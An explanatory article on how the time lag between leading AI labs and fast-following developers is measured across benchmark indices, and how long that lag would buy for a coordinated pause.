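# The measured lag between leading AI labs and fast followers, and the time it buys for a pause

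## What the lag is and why a pause depends on it

The lag between a leading artificial intelligence (AI) developer and a follower is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Most measurements up to December 2026 fall between about two and ten months. The lag matters for proposals to pause or slow AI development. If a group of companies stops at some level while other developers carry on, the others will probably reach it too, and the lag gives a first estimate of when.

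### Leaders, followers and open weights

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. People outside the companies see only the public frontier, which counts released models. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are at or near it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on 3 December 2026, with 368 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates. The order among the three depends on the test and the month. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on another Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

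A fast follower is a developer that reaches earlier frontier levels within months but usually doesn't set the frontier itself. The best known are the Chinese companies Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. A second-tier developer, such as Meta, is a well-funded company that usually trails the leading labs, whether or not it lets others download its models. In April 2026 Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes by combining many tests into a single scale. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with a slightly higher score two months earlier.

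The categories overlap, since Amazon, also a second-tier developer, released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and an open version of Muse Spark, which together represent the open-weight field at that date fairly well.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn a user's input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to share a model. A company can offer it only inside its own application, let other people's software send it requests through an application programming interface (API), or let customers adapt it while it stays on the company's computers. All of these leave the model closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download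 and run. It need not be open source, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private.

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through an API, on 23 October 2026, and released the weights on 4 November. It posted them on the public hosting site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A lag measured to the API date is therefore 12 days shorter than one measured to the release of the weights.

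Nobody can undo such a release. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them or post them elsewhere. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install later fixes. The company behind a closed model can change or withdraw it for every user at once.

### The capability gap and the lag

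Writers on this subject often use "gap" both for the capability gap, which is the difference in points between the leader's and follower's scores on one date, and for the lag, which is a length of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calls the lag the "gap" and calculates it as D − T, where D is the date the follower's model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score.

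The gap in scores between two developers can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the leader's score after t months is 100 + t²/4, so that it improves faster and faster, and the follower always has the score that the leader had four months earlier.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 116 | 104 | 12 points | 4 months |
| 12 | 136 | 116 | 20 points | 4 months |
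| 16 | 164 | 136 | 28 points | 4 months |
| 20 | 200 | 164 | 36 points | 4 months |
| 24 | 244 | 200 | 44 points | 4 months |

The gap more than triples in 16 months, but the follower still matches the leader's progress four months later. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's recent pace, so it widens when the leader speeds up, even if the lag stays the same. Conversely, if the leader's pace halves and the gap stays at 20 points, the lag has about doubled.

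Both the gap in scores and the lag in months change over time. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about 7 ECI points and three months behind the frontier on average. For the first months of 2026, the averages were 8 points and four months. The gap can also be sizeable when the lag is short. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had an index score of 51 in yaroslavvb's data, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 was at 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how much later GLM-5.2 reached 51, but doesn't directly measure how long Z.ai would need to reach 60.

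### Looking backward and looking forward

Two models provide a clear example of how to count the lag. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched several of its scores, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands now. On 20 January 2025, it was 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight developers will take to match the current frontier model. For o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it also turned out to be 4.3 months, but nobody could have measured it then. Anyone planning a pause faces the same problem, because the plan depends on when a frontier model that has no match yet will be matched.

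For the followers of December 2026, only the backward-looking figure is available. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index that Raschka used, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. It grows by a day each day until a new release cuts it again. Two published figures for the same model can differ for this reason alone, so it helps to know whether a figure is the lag at release or the lag on the day of writing. How long Moonshot or anyone else will take to reach the 368 points of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot be measured yet.

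Averaging the time that followers took to match each frontier level of the last half-year will give a result that is too low, because the average leaves out levels that no follower has matched yet, and those have the longest waits. Dating each interval by the follower's release avoids this bias, but it answers the backward-looking question.

The two lags are equal if the follower keeps retracing the leader's path at the leader's speed, as in the table above. A follower that has lost access to chips will take longer than the backward-looking figure suggests, and one that has found a cheaper training method may take less time. Forecasters have to guess at such changes. Dborin, in *Prediction*, named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier open model would appear, and on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. The guess was reasonable, since in October Kimi K3.1 Pro had come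 within three points of the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the scale Dborin plotted. In July, analysts cited in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought Moonshot's previous model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". By Raschka's count, that model was 95 days behind at its release.

### The nearest developer outside the agreement

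Restraint is a deliberate pause or slowdown by a group of leading developers. If all the members pause, the group keeps its lead until the first developer outside it reaches the level where they stopped. The lag that matters is therefore the one between the group's frontier and the best developer outside it, which changes depending on who joins.

If Anthropic paused alone, the closest company outside the pause would be OpenAI or Google. Leads among the top companies are short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Fortune (2026) quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead.

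If all three leaders paused together, the nearest outsider might be Moonshot, which was 93 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's figures. It might also be a second-tier company with a closed model, which would not appear in Raschka's comparison of open-weight releases. Muse Spark's two-month lag in April 2026 suggests that such a company can be closer.

If only open-weight models are counted, the time available would not change if Amazon joined the three. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, and Moonshot, at 93, would still be outside. Adding a member lengthens the time only if that member was the nearest outsider, and then only up to the lag of the next one. If every Chinese developer joined and Amazon did not, the time would rise from 93 days to 177. Even that overstates the benefit, because people would still have their copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an outsider could start from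 those.

These calculations assume that the forward-looking lag equals the backward-looking one, and they count only public models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The calculations still show why arguments about a pause are so often about who takes part. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that slowing down would probably be good if it could work, but could backfire if less cautious developers used the time to catch up. The company wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to take part.

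That summer, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American labs and officials feared that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models were catching up.

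### The spread of estimates

The time that the lag allows depends heavily on which measurement one uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days when its weights were released is at the short end. Epoch AI's averages on its general index are three and four months, and Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the lag on the same index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1. The figures are higher for narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, published in September 2026, and one of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, published in October. Estimates from 2026 based on tests with private questions reach eight or even ten months. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February, said only that the lag was "less than one year".

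Results on single tests vary even more widely than these averages. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, ahead of both Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). But on Terminal-Bench Science it scored 35.7, compared with 61.2 for Opus 5.5 and 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

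## Benchmark indices and how they turn scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark cannot track the lag for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. The best models then get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. Results also differ between benchmarks. An index addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Most published figures for the lag in general capability use two families of indices, from Epoch AI and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

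### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and models need not all take the same ones. The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Raw marks from an easy exam and a hard one are not comparable, but if some students take both, their results show how much the exams differ in difficulty, and testers can then place everyone on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to models and benchmarks instead of students and exams.

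Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises from there. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

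| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. A score of 60% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of 147.3, and 60% on WeirdML implies 150.5. A model usually has scores on several benchmarks, and these imply different capabilities. The fit is the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best accounts for all the models' scores together. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand, and the fit doesn't use release dates, computing power or who made the model.

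The resulting numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A gap in ECI points is easier to understand as a difference in benchmark scores. For example, when a follower scores 50% on a test, a leader 8 ECI points ahead should score about 84% if the test has ARC-AGI's slope and about 65% if it has WeirdML's.

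Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are weak evidence of capability. The current version of the fit produces a range of plausible values for each model. The published ECI is the average of that range, and it comes with an interval that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

### From a score to a date

On a chart of scores over time, the closed models that set a new record form a staircase. A follower's lag is the time from the first step at or above its score to its own release.

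Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 is a good example. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60 in the data that Epoch AI published that May. These were the records of the preceding months:

| Closed model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
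| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher, came out 153 days earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. By September, Epoch AI had revised both scores slightly, to 151.00 for Kimi K2.6 and 153.06 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the order stayed the same.

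The lag would be longer if it were counted from GPT-5 Pro, the last record model that Kimi K2.6 beat, which was released 195 days (6.4 months) earlier. No closed developer released a record model that scored between 150.21 and 153.45, so the date when the frontier reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 is a matter of convention. Counting from the first model that scored above Kimi K2.6 gives the shorter lag.

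Epoch AI's published averages use a more lenient rule, which allows for uncertainty in the scores. For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, so that some results appeared twice and others dropped out, and refitted the index each time. This procedure, called bootstrapping, gives each model a slightly different score in each round. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older record if it scores higher in at least 5% of the rounds. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro but failed it against GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag at release would fall from 153 days to 130.

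Epoch AI applied the rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. The four-month figure is useful to someone worried that a follower may already have caught up. Six months is probably the better estimate of how long followers take to reach a given level.

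### Epoch AI's estimates since 2024

The published estimates differ in what they compare and how they count:

| Estimate | Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | Open and closed | To 2024 | About 12 months | Not in ECI points |
| October 2025 | Open and closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 7 points |
| Data to December 2025 | China and the US | From 2023 | 7 months | None published |
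| May 2026 | Open and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

In 2024, TIME reported that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, estimated the general lag at about one year. A year later, Epoch AI rated the same Llama model as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama was released, which implies no lag.

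These two results are compatible because open-weight developers took 16 months to reach GPT-4's level, and closed models had barely improved in that time. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so each point corresponds to more than five months. When the frontier is nearly flat, a small error in a score causes a large error in the lag. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.97, which puts it 33 days behind, but a score three points lower would have put it 16 months behind.

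The rise from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 is weak evidence that the lag has grown. The October estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two estimates. In October it averaged over score levels and left out those that no open-weight model had yet reached, while in May it averaged over days, so that every day of waiting counted. It warned in October that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because some of the newest open-weight models had not been tested enough to receive a score.

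### Why China's lag differs from the open-weight lag

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The average lag for open-weight models over nearly the same years is half as long, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

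One reason is that the best open-weight model was sometimes American. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, open-weight developers had no measurable lag by the October 2025 method. The best Chinese model released by then, among those scored in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, at 125.34. It scored close to GPT-4 but more than a point below Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released almost five months earlier.

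The two estimates also define catching up differently. In the comparison of countries, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The October estimate treats them as equal if the difference is not statistically significant. Uncertainty intervals of four points or more are common in these data, so a model can trail by more and still count as equal under the significance rule, which gives shorter lags. By the one-point rule, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by the end of the data in December 2025, eight months after o3's release.

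The different averaging methods widen the difference further. The first Chinese model to reach GPT-4's level did so in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The China comparison averages over days, so this long wait weighs heavily in it. The October average is over score levels, and the wait has little weight there because the frontier rose by very few ECI points during those months.

The seven-month figure is therefore the better guide to a pause that includes Meta and every other American developer, while the open-weight figure suits a pause by closed developers only. The two averages use such different rules for catching up that subtracting one from the other would not measure the benefit of Meta joining.

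### Turning points into months

Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's average pace also converts it into months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, one point equals 26 days. The 8-point gap of early 2026 comes to 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months, but the published lag for the same period is four months.

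Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule. The four-month figure includes a generous allowance for uncertainty, while the 8 points are the best closed score minus the best open-weight score. The 8 points correspond to the six months that Epoch AI found when it required a higher score outright, which is within a month of 6.9.

The conversion assumes that the top score rises steadily, but it rises in jumps when labs release new models, so the converted lag can differ from the lag counted by dates. On 20 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, which converts to 5.3 months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points and the converted lag to 6.6 months, although the lag counted by dates had grown by only three days.

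The two methods agree when the frontier is close to its trend. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33 in the September data, 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5, then the leader at 162.48. That gap converts to 4.4 months. Counting by dates also gives 4.4 months, since Kimi K3 came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model with a higher score.

The weak point of the conversion is the rate of improvement it assumes. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would equal 16 months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. Gaps from 2023 and 2026 therefore need different rates, and neither rate can convert an average gap that covers both years.

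Unlike counting dates, the conversion can also forecast when a follower will catch up, by dividing the gap by the follower's pace instead of the leader's. From DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year. At that pace, open-weight developers would have needed a little over five months from 16 July, until late December 2026, to reach Claude Fable 5. Moonshot seems to have done it sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already above Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November. The comparison is loose because that is a different index, but it suggests that the five-month forecast was off by more than a month.

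### Lags on the Artificial Analysis indices

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The evaluations change between versions, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

yaroslavvb got round this by applying version 4.1 to every model back to 2023. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 set a new open-weight record, and their lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The drawback is that tests hard enough for the models of 2026 are far too hard for those of 2023. The old models all score near the bottom, where their order is mostly noise. A small model called Solar Mini came out ahead of several open-weight models that were clearly better at the time, and yaroslavvb had to exclude it.

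Raschka's figures come from the separate Progress Index. Several major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the closest at 64 days behind, while Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 175.

A follower's lag is lowest on the day it releases a record-setting model, then grows until its next record. If a follower is L days behind at each release and releases a model every T days, its average lag is L + T/2. Epoch AI dates the release of Kimi K3 to 111 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. If the next open-weight record takes as long, the lag will grow from 64 days at release to 175 days just before that record. The average over the cycle will be 64 + 111/2, or about 120 days, which is roughly four months and nearly twice the lag at release.

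A follower's new record doesn't always shorten the lag. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind on 20 April. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the lag rose to 210 days even though the new model scored one point higher. Both models scored below Gemini 3 Pro but above every model released before it, so the lag was still counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release. The lag reached 240 days in mid-July, then dropped to 133 when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

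### The same models on different indices

A model's measured lag can depend more on the choice of index than on anything its developer did. The ECI column below uses the September 2026 scores and counts each lag from the first closed model with a higher score, with no allowance for uncertainty. The last column gives the lags that Raschka and yaroslavvb found with the Artificial Analysis indices.

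| Open-weight model | First closed model above it on the ECI | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 months | 2.3 months (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | o1-mini | 3.4 months | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | o1 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) |
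| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 3.1 months (Raschka) |

The trend also depends on the index. For these six models, the lag grew between 2024 and 2026 on the ECI but shrank on the Artificial Analysis indices. yaroslavvb also found that the lag shrank, from a peak near ten months around DeepSeek V3 to about two to three and a half months since. Six models are too few to establish the trend, and yaroslavvb's early figures are the least reliable, for the reason given above. Small differences in ECI scores can also change the lag by months. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 8.5 months behind because it scored 149.24, just under GPT-5's 150.00. With 1.1 more points, it would have been about five months behind.

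Because the two indices disagree, neither one's estimate can be quoted as the lag. A claim that followers are catching up or falling further behind needs to hold on both.

### Percentages and user votes

Some comparisons of leaders and followers use votes instead of tests. On the website Arena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess. Stanford's yearly AI Index uses the ratings to express the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage.

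Such a percentage has little meaning even as a gap, because it depends on where the scale happens to start. If the leader has a rating of 1,500 and the follower has 1,470, the leader is 2% ahead and, by the usual chess formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−30/400)), should win 54% of the votes between them. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.2%, but the leader should still win 54% of the votes, because the formula uses only the 30-point difference.

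A 2% gap in ratings is even harder to convert into months, because the answer depends on when the leader had the follower's rating of 1,470. With the same gap, the follower is three months behind if the leader has been gaining 10 points a month, and ten months behind if the leader has been gaining 3. The ratings also depend on which answers people vote for, and a follower can produce equally popular answers without matching the leader on difficult technical work.

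### Errors that the averages hide

The uncertainty in a single score can double or halve the measured lag. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a 90% interval of 154.74 to 159.70. If the closed models' scores are exactly right, Kimi K3 was 7.1 months behind at release at the low end of that interval and 2.8 months behind at the high end. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because an error in a benchmark's difficulty shifts many models' scores together and partly cancels when they are compared, so Epoch AI compares models within each bootstrap round.

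Scores also change after publication as more results come in. Muse Spark's lag at release was about two months based on its May 2026 score, but by September the score had fallen to 152.56, which makes the lag 4.6 months. The score for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 rose from 149.94 to 150.85, which put it above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and cut its lag at release from eight months to 4.6. Estimates made within weeks of a release therefore deserve less weight, though they attract the most attention.

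Ageing benchmarks make the problem worse at the top of the scale. On a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 2.5 points, or about two months at the current pace. A few errors in the answer key could account for the second rise. Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests, but the newest models have taken the fewest of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, had no score in the data Epoch AI used at the end of May.

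The measured lag also depends on which date is used for the leader's model. Epoch AI's table lists both 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. A follower that matches o3 is 117 days further behind if the lag is counted from the announcement. For a pause, the earlier date is arguably the right one because it is closer to when the leader had the capability, but public indices nearly always use the later one.

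Measuring capability with a single score also assumes that it is roughly one thing. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. So a follower could be eight months behind on the index but level with the leader in the skill a pause was meant to hold back. Followers can also be further behind in a particular skill than on the index, as they are in cyber capabilities.

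Two of the known biases make the lag look too short. Leading closed labs don't always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions. Epoch AI thinks this may be because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

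## Held-out tests and unreleased models

The questions in a held-out benchmark are not public, so developers can't train on them. Comparing results on held-out and public tests gives a rough idea of how much public scores overstate followers' capabilities. The dates when labs began using their models internally give a rough idea of how much release dates understate the lag.

### How public scores can flatter followers

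Developers train language models on text from the internet. Once someone publishes a benchmark, copies of its questions and answers turn up on websites and in code repositories, and a developer that fails to filter them out trains its next model on them. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

A developer can also raise a score without using the questions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high mark. The tasks come in "environments", simulated settings with automatic marking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can easily raise their scores on a public benchmark by building many environments that closely mimic it. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the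 public tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic supplies with it.

Leaders can do all this too, so the measured lag is too short only if followers do it more. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) gives some reasons to think they do. Chinese developers want to appear close behind the best closed models, and they use benchmark scores to show it. The leading American labs pay very high prices for new environments, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese labs to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that someone can build an environment to mirror.

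Lambert thinks the difference in focus is slight, though, and calls it naive to attribute the followers' results to overfitting alone. Open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but they do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests that nobody had much reason to target.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that Epoch AI keeps private, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

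### Timing each score threshold

The lag estimates of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones come from eight private and nine public benchmarks. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points. For each threshold, they measure the time from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open-weight model does, and record that time as the lag on the day the open-weight model came out.

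Suppose three closed models reach 30% on a test in January, 35% in March and 40% in June. No open-weight model scores above 28% until August, when one reaches 40%. It catches up with all three closed models at once, after seven, five and two months, so the average lag is 4.7 months. Most published comparisons instead count from the first closed model with the same score, which gives a lag at release of only two months.

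The threshold method tends to give longer lags than release-date comparisons of the same models. One measurement of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave a lag of about ten months, although the analysts acknowledge that the model was not that far behind. The difference between the lags on private and public tests is more reliable than either lag alone, because both were measured the same way.

No benchmark covers every model, so the first model recorded as reaching a threshold may not have been the first able to reach it. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge each threshold crossing and reject it if a missing model would probably have changed the result substantially. They overruled some rejections as too cautious. About 110 crossings remained.

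The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and then grew, on both private and public tests. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made little difference from July 2024 on. Before that, the Chinese models were further behind.

Several biases could make these lags too long:

- **Lucky scores.** The first model to reach a threshold is often one that had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky. The analysts call this a winner's curse.
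- **Faulty hosting.** Testers who want to keep their questions private usually run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Bugs at these companies can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing.
- **Leaks to closed labs.** OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers send the "semi-private" ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through the developers' own APIs. Any benefit from this exposure goes to the closed models.

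Data quality also varies. A single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks. Four of the public benchmarks rely largely on scores that developers or other outsiders submitted.

The private tests differ from the public ones in content as well as secrecy. They include abstract puzzles, unusual machine-learning tasks and research-level mathematics, while several of the public tests are older exams on which most recent models do well. Followers might therefore be further behind on the private tests because the work is harder or less familiar, even if nobody had trained on the public questions. This matters less for a pause than it seems, because a lag in unfamiliar work is real whatever its cause.

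Cloutier and colleagues found the opposite trend on public tests. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of each. They estimate that this time has halved with each era. OpenAI's o1 models, which began the second era, kept their lead for 8.5 months, until DeepSeek released its revised R1 in May 2025. In the third era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is about 70% of o1's 8.5-month lead, not half.

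Much of the disagreement comes from how each method treats the original R1. Under the threshold method, R1 matched o1-preview on several tests after 4.3 months, and the lag appears to grow afterward because this early value is so low. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 12.1 points behind on their combined score, so they kept counting the lag for another four months. With so few models in each era, neither trend is well established.

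### A government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed similarly to GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own report placed the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

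Two of the nine tests were held out. One was PortBench, a test CAISI built in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2.

| Test | Domain | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
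| PortBench | Software | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
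| **Overall score** | | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

On the six public tests outside cyber, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim to have matched that model. On the two held-out tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 45% and Opus 4.6 about 62%. Contamination or tuning would produce this pattern but cannot fully explain it, because DeepSeek's model was also 14 points behind on the public cyber test. The mathematics tests had little room to show a difference, since all three models scored above 90%.

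The overall score comes from a form of item response theory. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's model has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio of the odds is probably between about 11 and 18.

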